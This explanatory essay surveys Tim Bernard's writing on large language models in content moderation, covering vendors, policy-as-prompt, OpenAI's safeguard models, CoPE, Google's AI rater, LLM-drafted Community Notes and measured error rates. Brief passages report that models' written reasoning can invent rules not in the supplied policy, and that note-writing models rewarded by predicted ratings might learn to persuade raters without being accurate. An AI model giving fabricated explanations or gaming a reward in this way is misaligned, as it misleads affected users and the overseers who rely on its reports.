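# Tim Bernard on large language models in content moderation

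## Who is Tim Bernard, and what does he say about AI moderation?

Tim Bernard is a technology policy analyst who writes about content moderation, the work of deciding which user posts a platform removes, labels, limits or leaves up. Since 2023 he has followed how platforms automate that work and whom they pay to do it. His main text on the subject is about large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can read instructions and answer in words. In *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Bernard (2025) concluded that it "seems inevitable" that platforms will increasingly use LLMs as moderators, and that the models have real potential in the job. He warned that independent researchers, regulators and people inside the industry have to stay watchful so that platforms use the tools for public benefit "and not just for affordable scale."

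### How platforms moderate posts

A platform begins with written rules. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Feerst argues that even a company that wants to moderate as little as possible ends up moderating. The industry calls the teams that do this work, and the wider job of protecting users from abuse, "trust and safety". In a workshop at Stanford University's *Trust & Safety Research Conference 2025*, staff of the chat platform Discord and of ROOST, an open-source safety group, divided moderation systems into detection, review and enforcement. Software or another user flags a post, a person or a program judges it against the rules, and the platform acts on the judgement or leaves the post alone.

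At first, people did most of the judging. As posts multiplied in the 2000s, the largest companies moved much of the review from their own staff to moderators employed by outsourcing firms, which the industry calls BPOs (for business process outsourcing). Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025), in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, traced the shift through interviews with experts in the field. Companies could outsource or automate a type of decision once they had turned it into a routine. They did this early on for spam and pornography, by the mid-2000s for copyright violations and child sexual abuse material, and by the mid-2010s for terrorism and extremism.

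The crudest form of automated moderation is a list of banned words. Such lists are inaccurate and hard to maintain, though many platforms still keep one for some sensitive terms, according to *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023). Classifiers came next, around 2016 by Bernard's account. A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts content into categories such as "hate speech" or "allowed". To build one, people label many past posts, and a training program adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The classifier typically gives each new post a score, and the platform removes posts that score above a chosen cut-off or sends them to a human moderator.

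Classifiers and people both make two kinds of mistakes. Suppose a platform bans posts that call immigrants vermin, and a user writes, "My uncle called immigrants vermin and I walked out." Removing that post would be a false positive, because the rules allow it. Leaving up a post that makes the insult in earnest, with one letter changed, would be a false negative.

The percentages for these errors depend on which total is used. If 50 of 1,000 posts break the rules and a classifier removes 60 posts, 40 of them rightly, it has made 20 false positives. That is about 2 percent of the 950 posts that follow the rules, but a third of the posts it removed. The classifier has also missed 10 of the 50 bad posts. A lower cut-off might catch some of those ten, but it would probably also remove more innocent posts.

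A conventional classifier learns a platform's policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so when a rule changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain the model. An LLM can instead take the written policy as input along with the post and assess whether the post breaks it. This is called policy-as-prompt. Its advocates argue, as Shulruff and colleagues put it, that one model can handle the vast majority of cases without retraining. If they are right, a platform can change a rule by editing the written policy.

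### The article of October 2025

Tim Bernard led the content moderation team at Seeking Alpha, a website for investment analysis, and earned an MBA at Cornell Tech, according to *Tim Bernard*, his contributor page at the online magazine Tech Policy Press. Five of his articles there relate to automated moderation. In July 2023 he reported from a trade convention on the companies that sell moderation services, and in March 2024 he reviewed a market report on the same companies. Two articles, from 2024 and 2025, discuss the yearly reports in which the largest platforms tell the European Union what risks they pose. His article on LLMs, published on 30 October 2025, reports on a conference and adds his own framing.

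Bernard ran no experiments for the article. He describes six talks from a conference held at Stanford on 25 and 26 September 2025, which had several dozen on its program. The keynote speaker was Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive and OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, who now has a startup selling LLM moderation. Willner had 45 minutes, and Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University had twelve for a research presentation. Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School, Ratnakar Pawar of Sony PlayStation and Haiwen Li of MIT gave "lightning talks" of seven minutes each. The sixth speaker was an engineer at Google. The article therefore relies largely on short accounts that people gave of their own work, and all three industry speakers described systems that their own companies had built. These accounts may still be accurate, but a reader who wants to know how a system performed has to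 go back to the papers, where they exist.

Bernard first explains why platforms want to automate moderation. Automation cuts costs and makes them less dependent on contract moderators, whom he describes as overburdened and frequently exploited, and who can suffer severe consequences from sifting through the worst user posts. He then discusses what LLMs might improve. Willner claimed that they make moderation more accurate and let platforms revise their rules faster. The Google engineer presented a system that vets social media posts appearing in some search results, while people check and correct its outputs.

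In the middle of the article, Bernard sorts the obstacles into technical and social ones. The technical obstacle is that LLMs often mistake counterspeech, which answers or condemns hateful or false speech, for the speech it quotes, as Gligoric's team found. The team reduced the error by changing its prompts, and Bernard infers that the difficulty is "by no means insurmountable". The social obstacle is that people tend to trust automated moderation less than moderation by humans, as Katsaros reported, though his team also saw a use for LLMs in explaining decisions to the users affected.

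Two of the talks led Bernard to add that an LLM can help with moderation without making the decisions. Pawar's team at Sony used LLMs to write extra training examples for classifiers that had been penalising friendly mentions of minority groups. Li's team had an LLM draft fact-checking notes, which human volunteers then rated. In his conclusion, Bernard finds promise in these supporting roles as well as in replacing moderators with LLMs that decide what stays up.

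From all this he takes the view that LLMs appear to offer a way to moderation that is more accurate, more equitable and more broadly acceptable. Those three adjectives are the nearest he comes to saying what "public benefit" would consist of. He sets no threshold for any of them, and he does not say what the researchers, regulators and insiders should do if a platform falls short. His open questions are more specific:

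- Nobody has yet measured what LLMs do to moderation across countries and cultures, a gap that Willner had also raised.
- Widespread LLM moderation might deepen the distrust that users already feel.
- There may be other blind spots like the confusion over counterspeech that researchers have not yet found.

"Inevitable" is the strongest word in the article, and Bernard supports it there with the incentives and a few company announcements. One of these, from Meta in January 2025, was about using LLMs to give a second opinion on some content, which falls well short of letting them decide. Later evidence supports him on the general direction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued in 2020 that the automated moderation platforms were adopting in the pandemic should be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), EFF gave up that hope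 and described automation as "a permanent feature" of how platforms govern speech. EFF was discussing automation and AI in general, so its judgement supports a forecast about automation better than one about LLMs in particular. In the second part of the series, York and McSherry (2026) called for accountability to keep pace, which is close to what Bernard had asked for nine months earlier.

### The companies that sell moderation

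Many platforms buy some or all of their moderation from outside vendors, and Bernard had been writing about these vendors for two years before the Stanford conference. In *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, Bernard (2023) reported from TrustCon, the trust and safety industry's annual convention in San Francisco. The convention drew more than 800 people, three times the previous year's attendance, while the big platforms were cutting their own safety teams. He divided the vendors into three groups.

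Most outsourcing firms that supply human moderators make their money mainly from customer service call centres. At the time, several told Bernard that a growing part of their business was labelling data for machine learning, which can be used to automate moderation.

A newer set of companies sells software in which a client's staff can run the whole moderation process. Bernard's examples include ActiveFence, Cinder, Checkstep and the French company Tremau. He explained that online platforms had less money to build such software themselves, and that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for them, made a product that promised compliance attractive.

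The remaining vendors sell single tools. Some verify identities or detect fraud, some investigate particular abuses such as illegal sales, and some offer AI classifiers. Hive, then ten years old, had classifiers for a very wide range of content. Bernard admitted that his groups overlapped. Spectrum Labs, for example, started with AI classification and later sold a full platform.

In this 2023 scheme, AI moderation is one product among many, and generative AI comes up mainly because it makes bad content easier to produce in bulk. By October 2025, LLMs had become central to Bernard's account.

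Bernard's view of the vendors in 2023 was broadly favourable. He proposed that "vendorization", the move from in-house teams to outside suppliers, could be the next step in how platforms share expertise. Because a vendor sees abuse on many platforms, it can spot a trend on one client's service and use what it learns to protect the others. It can also pool its clients' fees to build better tools than a small platform could afford. Two of the vendors he interviewed compared the field with cybersecurity and online fraud prevention, where large companies routinely buy outside services to work alongside their own staff.

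He saw a danger that access to these resources would be concentrated among a few suppliers. In a short parenthetical passage, he cited a report facilitated by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on the tendency of platforms to buy safety startups and keep their tools for internal use. Elsewhere in the article he mentioned that ActiveFence had just raised $100 million and that its chief executive planned to consolidate the market by acquiring smaller services. The plan is a fair example of the danger, though he did not make that connection.

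Two years later, Shulruff and colleagues drew on Bernard's survey and explained how the worry could come true. Vendors increasingly sell the software that platforms use to handle appeals and report to regulators. As other parts of the operation come to depend on that software, replacing it becomes expensive and risky. A handful of companies could then shape how the whole industry works, while outsiders find it harder to tell who is accountable for a decision. Another of their findings contrasted with the mood Bernard had recorded. Founders of tooling companies told Wright that the DSA had brought fewer new customers than many people expected, because smaller platforms mostly wanted consultants and auditors to get the paperwork right.

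In the 2023 article, Bernard named Unitary, which sells AI classification of video, as one of the newer companies with a better grasp of context, and he disclosed in the same sentence that he also wrote for it. The favourable description takes up only half a sentence in a long survey, but his connection to the company is still a reason to read his early optimism about vendors with a little caution. Unitary does not appear in the 2025 article.

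Bernard (2024) was more sceptical about the industry's prospects in his next piece on it, *Trust & Safety for Investors*, which reviewed a market report by the consultancy Duco. Duco had identified 222 companies in the field, about 62 of them software companies with trust and safety as their core business. A philanthropic fund whose backers included Google and Discord had paid for the report, which was meant to persuade investors. According to Techdirt, a technology news site, Duco forecast that the market for trust and safety software would double by 2028. Bernard thought the report valuable and its method reasonably open, since Duco had published a spreadsheet that let readers change the assumptions. He also noticed that the report contained little about risk. Duco discussed three risks: that the tech giants with the most money tend to keep the work in-house, that software gets cheaper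 over time, and that moderators at outsourcing firms might unionise.

He added four more risks to vendors. Several large platforms had cut their safety work without always damaging their reputations, which could lower expectations for all platforms and reduce total spending. If platforms instead took a renewed interest in safety, they might hire the talent back from the vendors. Governments could license favoured vendors and exclude the rest. Regulators' pressure for common standards, together with better AI classification, might also make vendors' products so similar that a new company would struggle to stand out.

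The last of these has different implications now that LLMs can follow rules written in plain language. Shulruff and colleagues explain that startups struggled in the 2010s because each client needed a classifier tuned to its own rules and few could pay for one. A general model that can apply any client's policy removes much of that cost, but it also leaves specialist vendors with less to sell. Vendors whose products look alike will tend to compete on price. If platforms can also cut their safety spending without much harm to their reputation, as Bernard observed in 2024, they have little commercial reason to pay extra for more accurate or fairer moderation.

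## How do language models moderate content, and what do their makers claim?

Under policy-as-prompt, an LLM reads the policy with each post and returns a label such as "allowed" or "breaks the rule", often with a written reason. Policy writers do most of their work before the platform relies on these labels. They test how the model applies their wording and revise it where the labels are wrong.

### Testing a rule on a model

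OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a process in which policy experts write a rule, collect a small number of posts and label them by hand. GPT‑4 then labels the same posts without access to the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT‑4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite the unclear part. They repeat the test until they are satisfied.

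Suppose a neighbourhood forum wants to stop people from calling their neighbours thieves, and bans "posts that accuse people of crimes". The experts have marked this test post as allowed: "Police have charged a man over the Elm Street break-ins, the Gazette reports." The model labels it a violation. The stated reason is that the post links a man to a crime, which is a fair reading of a vague rule. So the experts reword the rule: "Remove posts in which the writer claims that a particular private person has committed a crime. Allow posts that pass on news of an arrest, charge or conviction." The model now allows the news item and still removes "The man at number 12 steals parcels." The experts then rerun the other test posts, because the new wording could have caused errors in their labels.

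Human moderators also misread vague rules. *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024) contains the transcript of a talk Willner gave at Harvard that March. He recalled that when Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed particular things to remove and added anything else "sexually explicit". The moderators began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands. With an LLM, policy writers can test a rule and discover such a misreading within minutes. Willner told the Stanford conference that writing policy without such tests was "like designing airplanes without a wind tunnel," Bernard reported.

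The model's stated reasons may not describe how it arrived at the label. Willner called them "reason-shaped answers" and argued that they help people find the fault in their instructions whether or not the model is really reasoning. That seems right for policy writers, who can change the rule and see whether the label changes. A user whose post the platform has removed can't test the reason this way, so an invented one would do more harm to them.

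### OpenAI's proposal for GPT-4

OpenAI published the routine in August 2023 and invited anyone with paid access to GPT-4, then its leading model, to try it. The company claimed that the routine cut the time needed to write and revise a policy from months to hours. It also promised more consistent labels, since human moderators interpret detailed rules differently and take time to learn changes. It said fewer people would be harmed by reading the worst posts, because fewer would have to read them. OpenAI still wanted people to monitor the results and handle the difficult cases. For large volumes of posts, it suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

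The "months" are plausible because, as Willner explained at Harvard, moderators have to learn the new rule and label tens of thousands of examples before a platform can retrain a classifier. The "hours" cover drafting and testing a policy. OpenAI described no timed comparison between the two methods.

Human moderators often disagree with each other, so a language model need not be very consistent to match them. Willner recalled asking twelve full-time Facebook employees, who had been reporting child sexual abuse material for a year, to decide separately which images to report. They agreed only about 40 percent of the time.

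OpenAI also compared GPT-4's accuracy with that of people. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* recounted that, in the company's chart, GPT-4 performed about as well as people with light training but worse than experienced, well-trained moderators. Willner, whom OpenAI thanked in its announcement, said the model was probably less accurate than he was, but competitive with the median working moderator in at least some categories. At Harvard he said that he and a few engineers had needed only a week or two with GPT-4 to get it to agree with his decisions over 90 percent of the time. He did not say how many posts or which rules that figure covered.

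A model that matches a lightly trained moderator appeals to companies that already rely on such moderators. But Just Security concluded from the chart that companies wanting the best moderation should pay for knowledgeable employees who stay.

Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* doubted the promise of consistency. LLMs generate answers probabilistically, so the same post and policy may get a different label each time, and users already complain that platforms treat similar posts unequally. Techdirt also pointed to people who disguise abuse as ordinary speech and then protest when a platform removes it. Experienced staff learn to recognise this trick, but Techdirt saw little sign that AI could. It accepted that GPT-4 would be useful to safety teams but worried that companies would adopt the tool and forget the caveats. OpenAI's announcement did not address inconsistent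 labels or disguised abuse. A platform could at least measure the inconsistency cheaply by running the same posts through the model several times.

Boicel (2024) was harsher, concluding in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* that LLMs were not ready. Over six months she entered slurs and quotations containing them into GPT-4. A quotation from a Malcolm X speech drew an unexplained content warning, while slurs against Asian people drew milder responses or none. Boicel called the experiments "not scientific". They mostly tested how OpenAI's chatbot reacted under OpenAI's own usage rules, not how GPT-4 labels posts when a platform supplies a detailed policy. Her results are a reason to suspect uneven treatment of groups, but they don't measure it.

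### What OpenAI has offered since

In October 2025, a day before Bernard's article appeared, OpenAI released two models built for policy-as-prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model produces a conclusion and its written reasoning. The models are versions of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it when its labels matched the correct judgements of human experts.

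OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the test results. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3 percent and the smaller one 43.6 percent. GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2 percent, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent. The models' accuracy on any one policy must be higher than these figures, because a single wrong label loses the point.

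OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the safeguard models, which are also slow and need a lot of computing power. Internally, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of all the computing power in some product launches. The company also warned that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that differ from the policy supplied. Techdirt had raised much the same doubt about GPT-4's explanations two years earlier.

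OpenAI has since offered developers ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, formatted as prompts for the safeguard models (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). It still labels the models a research preview, and users have to run them on machines they control.

OpenAI's newest moderation tool, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), is a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It returns to the older approach of training a dedicated model for one task, and users do not give it a policy. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it is free to approved organisations that can review what it flags and report it to the American clearing house for such material. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which covers the training data, the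 tests and the known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, called this a rare move, because platforms had been depending on a few classifiers whose makers published almost no evidence of how well they worked. The choice of a trained classifier fits what OpenAI had said about its safeguard models. Accuracy matters more than being able to change the rule quickly when a category is fairly stable and mistakes are grave.

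### Willner, Chakrabarti and CoPE

After leaving OpenAI, Willner worked at Stanford with Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's civic integrity team. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) judged that LLMs could transform the economics of moderation but that off-the-shelf models were "quite brittle". The models lacked an intuitive grasp of human norms and tended to lose track of long instructions. They also cost too much per decision and were too slow to check posts as users submitted them. Willner compared moderating with GPT-4 to driving to the grocery store in a Ferrari.

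Careful drafting could make up for some of the brittleness. The two advised writers to define every important term, split broad bans into narrow categories, and list what a category excludes before what it includes. They found that if a hate speech policy doesn't name the groups it protects, a model may leave out gender or extend protection to hobbyists. The order of the categories also mattered because a model tends to put a post in the first one that fits. They conceded that policies written this way are tedious to maintain and so repetitive that people find them hard to read.

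Their longer-term answer was CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), a small model that only applied policies. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain how they built it from Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Their main idea was to train the model on policies that contradict one another. For each subject, such as hate speech, the team wrote a moderate policy and four others that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also wrote versions that differed in a single definition, for instance by dropping one protected group. They then labelled the same posts under each version. An insulting generalisation about a nationality might break a strict policy but comply with one that bans only threats, so it appears in the training data with both labels. To get both right, the model has to use the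 text of the policy rather than rely only on what hate speech usually looks like.

This works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear passages, the team had another LLM reword a policy without changing its meaning, then ran posts through an automated labelling tool based on GPT-4, once with each wording. People reviewed the posts whose two labels differed and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two wordings gave nearly the same results. The method saved a great deal of human labelling, but nobody looked at a post if the tool made the same mistake under both wordings.

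The tests used posts and policies that the team had kept out of training. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. The classifier in the earlier example, with 40 correct removals, 20 false positives and 10 misses, has a precision of 67 percent, a recall of 80 percent and an F1 score of 73 percent. The table gives Chakrabarti and colleagues' results, in percent, for CoPE and for GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024.

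| Test | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own test set | 89 | 93 | 91 | 97 | 78 | 87 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos test set | 80 | 88 | 84 | 91 | 78 | 84 |
| Toxicity (incivility in a conversation) | 93 | 87 | 90 | 64 | 89 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 96 | 83 | 89 | 95 | 72 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 83 | 93 | 88 | 84 | 93 | 88 |
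| Harassment | 69 | 78 | 73 | 100 | 17 | 30 |

These are strong results for a model that runs on one consumer graphics card and answers in under a fifth of a second, although GPT-4o is no longer a demanding comparison. The two models tied on Ethos, the only test set in the table that the team did not assemble itself. The team reports testing seven subjects, but the paper has no results for violent threats or drug sales. It also doesn't compare CoPE with a version trained without contradictory policies, so readers can't tell how much that method contributed.

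Other evidence suggests that the problem CoPE is meant to solve is real. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted from a policy only the rule that a text had broken, so a model following the edited policy should label the text safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its label to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for screening text against policies, did so in 36 percent, so it often kept enforcing the deleted rule. The test did not include CoPE.

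Bernard heard about CoPE in Willner's talk, before the paper came out. He reported Willner's claims that it is cheaper to run than the leading models, is less influenced by prior conceptions, and "can be finetuned for specific platform policies". Finetuning normally means further training, but CoPE's selling point is that a platform can edit the policy instead. Bernard also relayed Willner's hope that LLMs would explain decisions to users. The published version of CoPE can't do this, since it outputs only a 0 or a 1. Chakrabarti and colleagues list explanations as future work. They also state that they tested only American English and have not systematically checked whether the model treats demographic groups fairly.

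Willner and Chakrabarti now run Zentropi, a company that sells content labelling built on CoPE, so their published results also serve as evidence for their product. They have released the model, so outsiders can check it. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) described using the system to build a filter in about an hour for requests that an AI undress real people in photographs, after users of the chatbot Grok had made such images in large numbers. He reported that the filter worked well on the examples from X that he had used to build it, but acknowledged that he had not tried it on a second set. From this he argued that platforms that fail to stop such requests have chosen not to. The short build time is good evidence that drafting a filter has become easy, but he had not tested how well the filter would hold up against users trying to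 get around it.

Besides the gap in evidence across languages and cultures, according to Bernard, Willner asked at Stanford whether other training methods would do better, how platforms should cope with the complicated sets of rules that LLM moderation makes possible, and when a system should intervene with a user. In 2026 he added that testing is difficult because most public benchmarks don't disclose the instructions their human labellers followed. A rule like "this feels creepy" may also be impossible for a machine to apply. CoPE's training policies leave out anything that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, which excludes most misinformation and the bad-faith users Techdirt had in mind.

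### Google's AI rater

Bernard describes a narrower use at Google. Some search results include a row of social media posts called "Perspectives", and Google doesn't want to promote posts there that break its rules. It uses an LLM, which it calls an AI rater, to vet the candidates. For each topic, the prompt includes examples of clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable posts. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant material in a store and adds it to the prompt. People check the outputs and give continuing feedback. When certain keywords tend to mislead the model, the team adds examples containing them to its reference set.

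CoPE's makers used examples to train a model, whereas Google includes them in each prompt. A correction can therefore take effect without retraining, though someone has to keep making the corrections. Bernard explains the design of Google's system but gives no accuracy figures or other evidence that it works. His article carries a notice that it was initially wrong about an unspecified aspect of Google's research. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024) examines another way to divide the work, in which LLMs could choose the posts that most need a person's attention and help that person reach a decision.

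### Community notes written by LLMs

In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that LLMs write notes alongside people, but that only people rate the notes and so make the final judgement. Three of the authors worked on Community Notes at X.

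X does not simply count votes. Its algorithm models each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its good ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. A note that people on both sides rate well gets a high score, and X displays notes that pass a threshold. Li and colleagues wanted to use this score to train LLMs. A second model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, and the note-writing model would receive a reward for drafts with a high predicted score. Bernard wrote that the team had developed such a process, but in the paper it is an item on a research agenda.

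The authors saw several dangers in their plan. LLMs might learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate, or settle into a bland, inoffensive style. They might also produce more notes than volunteers can rate, and human writers might lose interest and leave.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, later tested an LLM note writer on X itself. The system used a series of prompts, searches and quality filters, and posted 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. X labelled the notes as AI-written, but raters of every political leaning still marked them helpful more often than human notes on the same posts. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among raters in the political centre, and smallest among those on the right. The LLM did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated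 content.

Yet X displayed 13 percent of the LLM's notes, against 18 percent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. X lets AI writers work on a post only after enough users have flagged it, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the LLM's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many would then have passed the threshold was not statistically significant.

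The explanation is convincing, but Li and colleagues had promised speed as one of the main benefits, and under X's rules the LLM was usually late. The ratings also measure how helpful a note seems to volunteers, so they can't rule out notes that are persuasive but wrong.

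## How often do language models get moderation decisions wrong?

Bernard's October 2025 article gives one error rate for LLMs, for recognizing counterspeech. Many platforms ban hateful claims but let people repeat them to object to them. To apply such a policy, a moderator needs the use-mention distinction, the difference between making a claim and talking about it. Bernard reported Kristina Gligoric's finding that LLMs, including the newest commercial ones, typically fail to tell counterspeech from the speech it answers in at least 15 to 20 percent of cases.

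### Counterspeech

Gligorić's published study, *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), is older than her talk and tested older models. The researchers collected 1,826 pairs, each containing a hateful or false claim and a reply that disputed it, usually repeating a few of its words. In one pair, a post calls a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply calls that claim inaccurate.

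The team asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the best of the three, mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. The team also asked whether each text was hate speech or misinformation, as a platform would. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 percent of the replies to hate speech (plus or minus about five points) and 10 percent of the replies to misinformation.

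The 15 to 20 percent that Bernard reported is close to the results for the abstract question. Gligoric may have shown newer results at Stanford, but in the paper GPT-4 would have wrongly removed about half that share of counterspeech. The two errors are still connected, since GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 percent of the replies whose use-mention status it had misjudged and 5 percent of the others. Its error rate also varied by subject, from about 12 percent of replies to hatred of Jews to 1 percent of replies to hatred of women.

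Gligorić and colleagues then tried chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason before it answers. Their prompt also defined the distinction, gave examples and stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. GPT-4's false positives fell to 1.6 percent for hate speech and 4.2 percent for misinformation, which supports Bernard's view that the problem can be overcome. The share of real hate speech GPT-4 caught fell from 80 to 78 percent.

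Suppose a platform receives 1,000 counterspeech posts. It would wrongly remove 150 to 200 of them at the rate Bernard reported, about 89 at the paper's 9 percent, and about 16 with the longer prompt. Compared with the paper's 9 percent, the longer prompt would prevent 73 wrongful removals, but it would also let through about 24 more of every 1,000 hateful posts. If hateful posts outnumber counterspeech by three to one, the extra hateful posts the platform missed would roughly equal the wrongful removals it avoided. That may be worthwhile, but the platform has to know its own mix of posts to judge.

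None of these figures is an error rate over all posts. If one post in a hundred were counterspeech, the 1,000 replies would be part of a set of 100,000 posts, and the 89 wrongful removals would be less than 0.1 percent of that set. They would barely lower the platform's overall accuracy, although all of them would affect people responding to abuse.

At least one recent model still wrongly flags text that quotes hate speech in order to challenge it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of four Chinese models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases that people had labelled as hateful or not. Each model scored above 95 percent when its accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless cases were averaged. Yet one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of 173 cases that quoted hate speech to challenge it, or about 16 percent.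 Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still cited the quoted words as grounds for flagging. The prompt contained no rule about quotations, so a platform that wrote one into its policy might see fewer of these errors.

### Ordinary posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, came closer to measuring errors in everyday use. They drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled them by hand, and gave the posts and Bluesky's policy to several models. Only 2.7 percent of the posts broke the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5, the best model, caught 67 percent of the rule-breaking posts, but 45 percent of the posts it flagged broke no rules. GPT-5.6 caught 58 percent, and 69 percent of its flags were wrong.

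The figures above look very bad for a system that removes posts by itself, but GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged only 3 or 4 percent of the allowed posts, which far outnumber the rule-breaking ones. Bluesky's moderation system wrongly flagged nothing in the sample but missed 88 percent of the rule-breaking posts. The sample contained fewer than 30 rule-breaking posts, so small differences between models mean little.

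The models did better when they had more of the policy. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the bare definitions of each label roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. This is some independent support for policy-as-prompt, although the models still made many mistakes with the full policy. Language models can also flag too little. In the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of harmful content.

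### Errors that fall on particular groups

Sony PlayStation's classifiers penalised friendly mentions of minority groups because the company had trained them on posts from past moderation, in which the names of these groups often appeared in abuse. A classifier trained this way can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse and flag "So proud of my gay teammates".

Pawar's team had an LLM write extra examples, also based on past moderation data, that were more varied and balanced hostile mentions of each group with harmless ones. The team also chose measures for each protected group and kept people involved at every stage. According to Bernard, this reduced the false positives that affected minority communities without a corresponding rise in false negatives. This is a company's account of its own system, and Bernard gives no figures for either kind of error. The method is plausible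 because it corrects the imbalance that caused the problem. The result doesn't show how well an LLM would moderate, since the LLM only supplied examples and the classifiers still scored the posts.

Wang and Song found a different pattern in LLMs that make the decision themselves. In the full HateCheck test, false positives differed between groups, largely because of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Most of these differences disappeared when Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck sentence templates and changed only the group named in each, so that any difference in errors had to come from the name.

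Some models still missed hate speech about some groups more often than others. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful statements about women than for otherwise identical statements about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike.

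Willner and Chakrabarti had advised policy writers to name the groups they protect. Wang and Song tried this by adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex among the protected characteristics, but the gap for women did not close. The list omitted immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss more abuse of immigrants, giving their absence from the list as the reason. Bernard had asked whether LLM moderation had blind spots besides counterspeech. The gap for women is a good candidate, although researchers had already reported it in older classifiers in 2021.

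### Agreement between models, with people and on repeated runs

A platform that switches to another model may change its moderation decisions even if its rules stay the same. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on 1.34 million artificial English sentences. Four were general LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other three were OpenAI's moderation service, one from the French company Mistral, and Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is. Most of the sentences combined one of 125 groups with a stock insult, and many added a call to exclude or harm the group.

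The researchers compared the systems' scores for each sentence on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.51 for Perspective and 0.94 for Mistral's service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's service to 0.94 with Mistral's. The systems were most consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation, and least consistent about groups defined by education, class or interests. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03.

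These gaps don't translate directly into different decisions. OpenAI's service appeared to flag sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's those above 0.63, so the same score could lead to removal under one and approval under the other. The researchers also deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, so their results show how much the choice of system matters when a platform leaves the definition to the vendor.

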